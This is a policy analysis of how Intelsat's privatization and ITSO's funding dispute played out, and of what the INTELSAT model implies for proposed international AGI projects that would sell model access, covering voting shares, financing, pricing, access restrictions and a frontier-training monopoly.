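Shortly after Intelsat was sold to private investors, Katkin examined the main fears about its privatization. His main economic concerns were that prices might rise, ITSO might close and Intelsat might go bankrupt. He also considered whether the United States might use its authority over the company to cut off other countries. He concluded that the risks to worldwide connections were "sufficiently remote and improbable" that they would remain highly secure.

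Katkin relied on the company's legal commitments on prices and its probable ability to meet them. But Masambu wrote in May 2025 that the lifeline contract had ended at least three years earlier. The general duty to serve dependent users remains, but without the contract that made it a definite promise.

Prices have not necessarily risen since the contract ended, because cables and other satellites may have given these countries alternatives. Masambu's list of problems with the agreement does not mention high prices, but this is weak evidence because he also complained that ITSO did not receive enough information from Intelsat.

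Katkin's second concern was that ITSO might close in 2013, after its first twelve years. It stayed open, and according to ITSO (2026), its members decided that Intelsat's public duties remained as important as they had been in 2001. ITSO now has 149 member countries.

The political fear was that the US government might regard a country as hostile and order Intelsat to stop serving it. Katkin thought American law strongly protected the company's ability to serve every country. Congress could change the law, but he expected US membership of the WTO to be a significant obstacle.

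In its complaints of 2025 and 2026, ITSO raised funding, information and arbitration, but did not mention any country losing service because of US sanctions. Katkin's conclusion therefore seems to have held so far. But the obstacle he described has weakened, because the WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses a WTO case can still appeal, but the body cannot hear the appeal.

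Intelsat's bankruptcy was the most important test because it actually happened. Katkin had predicted that the company's commitments to developing countries would survive bankruptcy. The public services agreement did survive, but the proceedings badly weakened the organization responsible for enforcing it.

### The funding dispute and Intelsat's bankruptcy

A fund created at privatization paid ITSO's costs until 2012, and Intelsat paid them directly from 2013. The agreement required ITSO's Director General and Intelsat's chief executive to negotiate the amount "in good faith", on the basis of ITSO's principles and spending during the first twelve years.

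This worked without serious trouble until July 2019, when Intelsat sharply cut its payments, according to ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre el Convenio de Financiamiento* (2026). The figures below for later years come from the same report.

| Year or agreement | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| 2001 | $1.3 million |
| 2019, before the cut | About $1.8 million |
| Budget that ITSO's members approved for fiscal year 2026 | $1.355 million |
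| Intelsat's offer for fiscal year 2026 | $999,000 |
| SES's agreement for fiscal years 2026 to 2028 | $1.2 million |

ITSO began arbitration late in 2019. The case used up its entire contingency fund for such disputes, which had been set at $500,000 in 2001 and about $620,000 in 2013. Intelsat, heavily indebted, then entered bankruptcy in 2020, and the arbitration stopped before a final ruling. Masambu maintains that the bankruptcy prevented ITSO from winning, but without a ruling, nobody can know whether it would have won.

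In 2021 and 2022 ITSO was so short of money that some member states voluntarily contributed about $111,000 to keep it running. Masambu's successor, Renata Brazil-David, reports that Masambu had told these states Intelsat would repay the money, but it did not. ITSO also owed its legal adviser $19,750. ITSO's *External Auditors Report FY 2025* (2026) still lists, among the most sensitive parts of the accounts, the note on whether the organization can continue operating.

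ITSO's papers give no explanation from Intelsat, and Masambu says he never learned why the company abandoned the earlier arrangement. The agreement gives Intelsat some defense, because it calls for a negotiation without guaranteeing a minimum payment and does not oblige the company to accept the budget that ITSO's members approve. Intelsat could also have argued that ITSO needed less money as dependent countries found other links.

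Intelsat's unilateral cut is hard to reconcile with negotiating in good faith. The cut came before the company's bankruptcy, so bankruptcy cannot fully explain it, though Intelsat may already have been trying to save money. In early July 2025 the company offered terms that Brazil-David describes as take-it-or-leave-it, which left a $356,000 gap in ITSO's budget. It then missed the first payment.

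### Could Intelsat have rejected the agreement in bankruptcy?

US bankruptcy law lets a company reject an executory contract, one under which both sides still have duties to perform. ITSO feared that Intelsat might use this power to end the public services agreement, or that a court might restrict ITSO's funding while it considered whether to allow the rejection.

Masambu gave several reasons why the agreement was not such a contract:

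- It imposes duties on Intelsat for ITSO's benefit but none on ITSO for Intelsat's benefit.
- Intelsat has no right to terminate it, and only ITSO's member states can bring it to an end.
- The treaty describes it as a legally binding means of enforcing the Core Principles, not as a commercial contract.
- Governments decided its contents, so the two sides did not bargain as independent businesses.

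To support the last point, he noted that Conny Kullman had signed for both sides, as INTELSAT's outgoing Director General and as Intelsat's chief executive.

The first reason bears most directly on the legal definition of an executory contract. Intelsat could have replied that ITSO had work to do under the agreement, such as helping to settle disputes over lifeline contracts, but that reply weakened once those contracts ended. The other reasons show that the agreement was unusual, but an unusual contract can still be executory.

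In 2026, ITSO was still considering whether the company could reject the agreement under US bankruptcy law. Its *Tentative Working Agenda/AP-42* (2026), prepared for that autumn's Assembly of Parties, includes a legal analysis of the question.

### SES takes over

In April 2024 SES, a satellite company based in Luxembourg, announced that it would buy Intelsat. In September ITSO told the FCC that a commercially strong Intelsat offered the best chance of preserving the public duties. But it also asked for a better approach to its own funding and for assurances that the license conditions would remain.

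The FCC approved SES's purchase of Intelsat on 11 July 2025, according to ITSO's letter to its members, *FCC Approval Granted for SES Acquisition of Intelsat* (2025). SES had already made a national security agreement with the US government, which therefore kept considerable influence over the satellites under a foreign owner. SES completed the purchase on 17 July 2025, and its *Full Year 2025 Results* (2026) include Intelsat from that date.

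SES and Intelsat told the FCC they intended to remain bound by the public services agreement. ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre la adquisición de Intelsat por SES* (2026) summarizes the FCC's finding that the sale changed neither Intelsat's duties nor the existing license conditions. The finding did not solve ITSO's funding problem.

On 8 December 2025, SES replaced Intelsat's last offer with a three-year agreement worth $1.2 million a year, payable quarterly. Masambu's term had ended on the day SES completed its purchase, so ITSO and the company both had new leadership. Brazil-David credits SES's goodwill for the agreement, but the change of leadership at ITSO may also have helped.

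In 2024, ITSO's members had asked for an agreement covering several years, payments that rose with inflation, and a way to rebuild the contingency fund. SES granted only the multi-year agreement. Adjusted for inflation, $1.2 million is about half of what ITSO received in 2001, and the organization still has no reserve for another arbitration.

A working group of members recommended looking for ways to improve the public services agreement. In ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre las posibles revisiones al Acuerdo* (2026), Brazil-David advised waiting until the relationship with SES had developed. SES would have to agree to any change, and she saw no compelling reason for it to do so.

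Waiting protects the improved relationship, but it leaves ITSO dependent on SES's goodwill. ITSO probably had more leverage while SES still needed the FCC's approval. If a future owner cuts the payments again, ITSO will have to rely on the same vague clause and will have no money for lawyers.

The Assembly of Parties met in Washington from 30 September to 2 October 2026. Its agenda covered the SES agreement, the company's performance and ITSO's goals up to 2028. Trend's *Azerbaijan re-elected to ITSO Advisory Committee* (2026) reports Azerbaijan's election to the advisory committee for 2026–2028. In ITSO's (2026) draft budgets for the meeting, spending for fiscal years 2027 and 2028 exactly matched what SES had agreed to pay, so the company's contribution determined how much supervision ITSO could plan.

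### Why IMSO has had the clearer task

IMSO supervises a specific service that ships need in an emergency. It can check whether the service is working, and the IMO can act if it is not. ITSO has to judge whether worldwide coverage and access are adequate, which is much harder to check. Its task also seems less urgent in places that can now use cables or other satellites.

| | IMSO | ITSO |
|---|---|---|
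| Duties it supervises | Distress and safety services for ships | Worldwide coverage, service to dependent users and equal access |
| Companies | Every recognized provider | SES, as Intelsat's successor |
| Funding | Members approve a budget and divide it among providers by formula | The Director General negotiates with the company |
| Cost of arbitration | The company pays | ITSO pays unless the arbitrator awards it costs |
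| Main sanction | The IMO can withdraw recognition | Governments can give certain frequencies only to companies with an agreement |

IMSO's role no longer depends on one company. Its *Reference Public Services Agreement* sets standard terms for all providers, and Inmarsat's 2025 agreement follows them closely. Inmarsat cannot reduce IMSO's budget simply by refusing to negotiate, and if Inmarsat fails, IMSO will still have other services to supervise and other companies to help fund its work.

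ITSO has tried to broaden its role. It offers member countries training in satellite technology and regulation, and Masambu argued in 2025 that it should move from supervising Intelsat toward cooperating with it. He pointed to Eutelsat IGO, the treaty body left after Eutelsat's privatization, which works closely with Eutelsat and has amended its agreement with the company seven times since 2001. Cooperation could bring ITSO better information and steadier funding, but if ITSO needed Intelsat's goodwill to pay its staff, it might hesitate to criticize the company.

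ITSO's 2026 agenda includes requests from the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Denmark for rulings on domestic telecommunications services. These requests suggest that the treaty still matters to some countries, though they do not show how many countries depend on SES for their international links.

ITSO has also drafted an agreement for other satellite operators. A company with only one satellite would have to contribute to worldwide coverage rather than provide all of it, but would still have to offer equal access. Each operator's payments would depend on how many of its satellites the agreement covered.

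This would make ITSO more like IMSO, but satellite companies have less reason to join ITSO than IMSO. A company needs an agreement with IMSO to provide recognized distress services to ships, but it needs one with ITSO only if it wants to use the Common Heritage frequencies, most of which SES still holds.

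## What the model implies for an international AI project that sells model access

Several researchers want governments to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together, and some have based their proposals on INTELSAT. Forethought, a research group, defined AGI in 2025 as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Such a project would sell access to its AI models over the internet, much as INTELSAT sold circuits.

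### Two proposals from Forethought

In their 2025 report, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that INTELSAT shows countries can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance, and that the United States and its allies both gained more than if the United States had acted alone. They suggest starting with a few allies, interim terms and weighted votes. They don't claim that a joint AGI project is desirable, and they leave membership, voting shares and enforcement to later work.

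The report concentrates on INTELSAT's early years. It measures INTELSAT's success by the global coverage achieved in 1969, a near-monopoly that lasted more than a decade, and the weakness of the Soviet rival. It gives only a few lines to the later decline, when INTELSAT's pricing and ownership rules came under the most strain.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is much more specific and includes a draft treaty. Its author calls it work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies to develop AGI. Members would ban frontier training runs (the computations that produce the most powerful models) outside the project.

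The United States would own 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would own 15 percent between them. Countries "in good standing", which include nonmembers that agree not to train frontier models, would share 10 percent. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would have no votes. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes.

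The American share of the votes could be much higher than 52 percent. If companies bought all of the 23 percent and the shares reserved for countries in good standing carried no votes, only the founders would vote, and the United States would have 52 votes out of 67, or 78 percent. Under the draft treaty, it could then make even major decisions alone. The summary of the proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty omits that condition. Without it, other countries would have to buy at least 11 of the 23 percentage points to bring the American share of the votes down to two-thirds.

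Like Intelsat's 1964 agreements, these terms would be provisional. Members would negotiate permanent ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The United States gave up a good deal of control in Intelsat's permanent agreements of 1971, partly because other countries were catching up. A country whose lead in AI was growing would have less reason to do so.

### Leaks, safeguards and rival designs

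One objection to the 2025 report is that a shared project could hardly keep its technology from spreading, which might be reason enough not to build it. INTELSAT's members had free access to inventions, and such access would be dangerous for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. MacAskill and Hadshar left the problem to future work but noted that sharing some technology might be desirable because it would keep power from concentrating.

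The 2026 design encrypts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and divides them among the founders. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them. This would protect stored copies fairly well, but every data center that runs the model for customers needs the weights in usable form, so a thief could try to take them there. Forethought concedes that more participants could make security harder. However, a country that benefits from the project has less reason to steal from it or build its own.

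*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a geopolitics division with detailed plans for stolen model weights, an adversary's AGI, military threats and attempts by insiders to seize power. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. A project could adopt these measures whether one country or many owned it.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies develop AGI under rules set by governments, and that people around the world buy shares in those companies. He admits that this is very imperfect but considers it more inclusive and practical than plans modeled on INTELSAT, the Manhattan Project or the European physics laboratory CERN, especially if AGI arrives soon.

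Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, came close to this arrangement when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), the company planned to offer them in Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and parts of Europe as well as the United States. These buyers got very little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single founders' share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters and no right to profits. An independent trust chooses most of the directors. INTELSAT gave foreign investors votes as well as returns, which is an advantage over ordinary shareholding if the aim is to limit one country's power.

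Forethought's author tentatively prefers an international project. His main worries are bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power, and he has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

### Raising the money

COMSAT raised $200 million from its shareholders, which Forethought estimates is $2 billion in today's money. A project that follows the 2026 design would have to finance far more, because Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

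If countries in good standing paid nothing for their 10 percent, the other owners would cover the whole $1 trillion. The United States would pay about $578 billion. The eight other founders would pay $167 billion in total, or about $21 billion each if they split it equally. That $21 billion is roughly 8 percent of New Zealand's annual economic output. INTELSAT's minimum share of 0.05 percent, which was worth about $840,000 in 1993, would cost $500 million in this project.

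Some of Inmarsat's members refused to help finance the $2.6 billion ICO telephone network unless their liability was limited. Members of an AI project would have much more to fear, because its models could help cause a disaster. The project would need limited liability from the start, and its members would have to decide who would compensate victims if the project could not.

Private investors have shown that they will put very large sums into AI. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026, according to a company statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its share sale raised another $91.6 billion before fees, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026), and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports a further private sale of $26 billion. INTELSAT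 needed its members' money partly because nobody knew whether satellites would be profitable. Governments can't give that reason for an AI project today, although a trillion-dollar training run might still be more than one company could fund.

### If one member's demand grew tenfold

INTELSAT's yearly resets had to keep up with traffic that grew by about 25 percent in 1980, and demand for AI can grow much faster. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) explains that customers who had spent $100 a year earlier were now spending about $900.

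If every member's use grew ninefold, nobody's share would change, though the project would need far more capital. Problems arise when one member's use grows much faster than the others'. Suppose a member accounts for 5 of every 100 units of use and its demand grows tenfold while everyone else's stays the same. It now uses 50 units out of 145, or 34.5 percent, and must buy 29.5 percentage points from the other members.

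Under INTELSAT's rules, the growing member would have bought its additional share at accounting value. Anthropic has raised about $259 billion, which can serve as a rough accounting value for a project of the same size. At that value, the member would owe $76 billion in one payment. Inmarsat's rules, which let a share rise by no more than half at each reset, would spread the purchase over five years.

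The price is a harder problem than the timing. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in November 2026, including stock options and similar rights. At that valuation the same 29.5 points would be worth about $440 billion, so the other members would have to give up some $365 billion of value because another member's demand had grown. Satellite owners accepted accounting value for decades because the gap between it and market value was modest and they mostly wanted the service. With a gap this wide, members would fight over every reset, and a government might buy queries it didn't need to acquire cheap shares.

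The payments between members before each reset would still work. If the project distributed $50 billion to its owners that year, the fast-growing member would pay the others about $15 billion for the use of their capital. A project could keep this part of INTELSAT's system and let members trade shares at a market price.

Forethought's design fixes the founders' equity, which avoids resets but makes the price of access a permanent source of conflict. Suppose the United States owns 52 percent, accounts for 40 percent of use, and the project distributes $50 billion a year. The United States would then receive $6 billion a year more than if its share matched its use, paid by other users. Higher prices would increase that sum. The draft treaty does not list prices among the major decisions, so the United States could raise them on its own. If it accounted for more than 52 percent of use, it would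 instead gain from lower prices, and could lower them on its own.

### One price when every query costs money

INTELSAT could offer a uniform charge cheaply because most of a satellite's costs were fixed. An AI model, by contrast, occupies expensive chips for every answer, and a long programming task takes far more computing than a short question.

If 99 short questions cost 1 cent each to serve and one long task costs $1.01, a single price of 2 cents per request covers the total of $2. But long tasks are such a bargain at that price that customers will order more of them. With 90 short questions and ten long tasks, the total is $11, so the price has to rise to 11 cents, and customers with short questions will look for another supplier. AI companies already avoid this problem with most of their business customers by charging for tokens, the small units of text or code that a model reads and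 writes.

One price per token for every country would be easier to defend than INTELSAT's uniform charge, which relied on busy routes to subsidize low-traffic ones. A question from Kenya costs about as much to answer as the same question from France, so a single token price would not need that kind of subsidy.

Equal prices might not be the best way to help poor countries, however, and INTELSAT's rule would forbid giving them a discount. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and received $16.3 billion in revenue. That left about 85 cents of every dollar after serving costs, or 66 cents after fees to sales partners and marketing. If a project had similar costs, it could sell a dollar's worth of access to a poor country for 50 cents and still have 35 cents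 left for training, before any fees.

Cheap access would also be easy to abuse. A buyer in a poor country could resell it abroad. Competitors could use it for distillation, which means training their own models on another model's answers. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic has been trying to limit the practice. Distillation makes the leak problem worse for any project that sells access, because guarding the weights does not stop customers from copying what the model can do.

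Shortages would also be a problem for a uniform price. INTELSAT usually had spare capacity, but Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its supply of computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5 billion of computing capacity secured at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under long contracts and largely caused an operating loss of $567 million. If one member with a tenth of all use had made such purchases necessary, under a uniform price it would have paid only about $500 million of that bill and the other members $4.5 billion. A project would have to make members reserve capacity in advance and pay extra for anything beyond it. INTELSAT's experience with traffic forecasts suggests that members would estimate their needs badly, but they would have less reason to overestimate if they had to pay for what they reserved.

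### Equal access and dangerous capabilities

INTELSAT's duty to serve everyone carried little danger because a telephone circuit gave no country a new weapon. AI developers already give some customers more access than others. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers the full cyber capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model.

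An international project would have to choose who gets the full version from among its members' citizens, companies and agencies. Every member's cyber defense agency would have good reason to request it, but the same skills would help that member's intelligence service attack other countries. The project could apply identical conditions to everyone, for example by giving the strongest tools only to organizations that pass a security check. INTELSAT similarly set different terms for different types of use. But somebody has to run the check, and members would probably trust an applicant from an allied country more readily than one from a rival.

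Forethought doesn't promise equal access. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that founders might get full access to the technology and later members less. Under the 2026 design, nonmembers in good standing get restricted access and a fraction of the profits, and all other countries lose their AI-related trade with the project's members. The summary promises nonmembers cheap access, but the draft treaty only lets them buy it, without guaranteeing a low price.

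A finding on whether a country is in good standing counts as a major decision, so the United States could block any it disliked. A poor country that depended on the project for medical or government work would be in a weaker position than INTELSAT's small customers were, because it could lose access over a political dispute.

China could join later and buy shares. The Soviet Union joined Inmarsat without a veto, but Inmarsat was a safety service for ships and threatened nobody. To join the AI project, China would have to stop its own frontier training and rely on the project's, even though the United States would hold most of the votes.

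New models would also need approval far more often than new satellite services did. Anthropic released two major models in September 2026 alone. The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for each decision on when to deploy a model. Members could approve general safety conditions in advance and leave individual releases to the staff, as INTELSAT's Board did with daily operations. That would be quicker but would weaken the main check on American control.

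### Selling through national resellers

Like INTELSAT, Anthropic depends heavily on resellers. Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services brought in 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). The three companies bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic.

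Anthropic calls the three companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". That description would also have fit the many INTELSAT Signatories that owned cables. An AI company can evidently grow quickly while selling through resellers.

Cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models take a large cut. Anthropic's fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from the first half of 2025, while the cloud companies brought in about $7.8 billion. If the cloud companies received nearly all the fees, they kept about a third of what their customers paid. In the late 1980s, COMSAT's markup was just under half of what AT&T paid for a digital circuit. Cloud customers who find the fee too high can switch to another cloud or buy directly from Anthropic, but a customer who had to buy through a single national reseller could do neither.

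INTELSAT had to guess at demand because it was distant from its users. An AI model, by contrast, has to process every request, so whoever runs it can in principle learn which tasks it fails at, even if a reseller handles the billing. Whether the project could keep and study those requests would depend on its contracts.

Governments might well refuse to let the project store their questions. A Japanese ministry would hesitate to allow this if the project had an American majority, and a national reseller could promise to delete the ministry's questions. The project would then lose much of the feedback that helps developers improve their models. The size of that loss is uncertain. Anthropic improved its models while almost half of its revenue came through resellers, but it also had direct contact with many large customers. By the third quarter, more than half of the customers spending at least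 $100,000 a year used one of Anthropic's own applications as well as its developer platform. A project would do better to sell directly and also let national resellers compete with its own service.

### Companies that already have the customers

INTELSAT's first owners were also its buyers, and no private company, not even AT&T, was selling satellite circuits when it began. An AI project would start with strong rivals already in business. This difference seems to be the comparison's most serious weakness. MacAskill and Hadshar list private control of AI among the differences, but they discuss it mainly as a lack of government experience.

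Anthropic's sales alone show how much the market has grown. The company reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as a year earlier. It also reports more than 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 in the previous twelve months. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) puts its 2025 revenue at $4.59 billion. By the end of October 2026, Anthropic's sales had reached an annual rate of $81 billion. The table compares these figures with INTELSAT's, without adjusting for inflation.

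| | INTELSAT | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $200m planned for the first system; $1.7bn of owners' equity in 1993 | About $259bn raised by November 2026 |
| Revenue | About $1bn a year in 1999 | $17.0bn in one quarter of 2026 |
| Spending commitments | $1.7bn at the end of 1993 | $900.9bn in November 2026 |

The last figure comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). It covers spending over many years, mostly on computing capacity. Some of the agreements are conditional, so Anthropic may spend less. Even so, the figure is more than 500 times what INTELSAT had on order, and Anthropic is only one of several competitors.

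Governments could not easily buy these companies out. At the valuation investors paid in November, Anthropic alone would cost more than the trillion-dollar training run in Forethought's proposal. Forethought instead proposes that the project hire the companies as contractors and own the resulting models. Hughes worked for INTELSAT on comparable terms, but Hughes built satellites and did not sell telephone calls, so INTELSAT was not its competitor. An AI company with $81 billion in annual sales would want very favorable terms to help create a competitor.

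Inmarsat is a more encouraging precedent because it began by leasing capacity on COMSAT's existing satellites instead of competing with them. An AI project could likewise start by buying access to existing models for its members, which would cost less and let it learn what they needed. But COMSAT became Inmarsat's largest owner, so it had a stake in the new organization's success. AI companies would probably want a similar stake, and the 23 percent of equity that would be for sale under Forethought's proposal might provide it.

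A project whose owners are also its customers could have more predictable demand than today's AI companies. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $269 billion over the next decade whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Two of them provided nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. Governments that had invested in a project could promise to buy a fixed amount from it for years, which would make its large computing contracts much safer. They would still have to persuade their own companies and citizens to use it. Even INTELSAT's owners began moving calls to their own cables once that suited them.

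### Would a legal monopoly last?

Forethought proposes banning these rivals from the frontier. Under the draft treaty, anyone in a member country would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 computing operations, and would have to accept checks that the model could do little to automate AI research.

Such a ban would cover AI companies' most successful products. Claude Code, which writes software, has driven much of Anthropic's growth, and Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's own code in September 2026. A more capable version would probably be what the checks were meant to stop. In 1962 Congress could give satellites to a new company before anyone had built a business on them. Banning the next generation of a product with thousands of large customers would meet far more resistance.

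Suppose governments managed it anyway. INTELSAT's protection lasted a fairly long time, but it weakened in stages:

| Year | Event | Years after INTELSAT began |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | INTELSAT approves a regional system for Western Europe | 15 |
| 1984 | President Reagan allows private American competitors | 20 |
| 1988 | PanAmSat launches its satellite and AT&T completes a transatlantic fiber cable | 24 |
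| 1992 | INTELSAT opens everything but basic telephone service to rivals | 28 |

A fifteen-year monopoly would be more than enough for Forethought's purpose. It wants the project to have at least a short monopoly so that it could slow down at dangerous moments, and considers the ability to pause for even a few months hugely valuable. Competition makes pausing difficult. Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, but thezvi concludes from the company's filing that it won't slow down for long unless the rest of the industry does too. The satellite dates therefore damage the proposal less than they first appear to. They may still be too optimistic a guide for an AI project, because INTELSAT started without competitors and the United States controlled nearly all the available rockets.

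The way the protection failed is more worrying, because the United States, which had done more than any other country to create INTELSAT, let private rivals in against the wishes of the other 108 members. Forethought's treaty makes enforcement a major decision that needs two-thirds of the votes. With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could block any action against itself, including action over a secret or openly authorized American training run.

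The law also failed to cover telephone traffic that moved to fiber. A limit on computing operations has a similar gap. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model as capable as one that takes 8 × 10^27 operations today would fall below the limit in three years. The project could lower the limit, as the draft treaty allows, but then it would have to monitor many more companies and laboratories.

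Control over chips might hold up better than either rule. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that currently have no substitute, and the Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make the most advanced chips. Forethought hopes these suppliers would refuse to sell to countries outside the arrangement. The United States had similar control over rockets in the 1960s, which weakened when Europe launched its own in 1979. The difference with chips is that the allies have something the United States needs.

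That gives the allies more power than the Europeans had in 1964, but they would lose much of it once the United States had enough chips, and the design puts half of the project's computing capacity in the United States. Forethought therefore proposes giving the leaders of all the founding countries kill switches for the data centers. If each leader could act alone, any of nine governments could cut off customers' service. A hospital or a bank might well prefer a private supplier, if any remained in business under the treaty.
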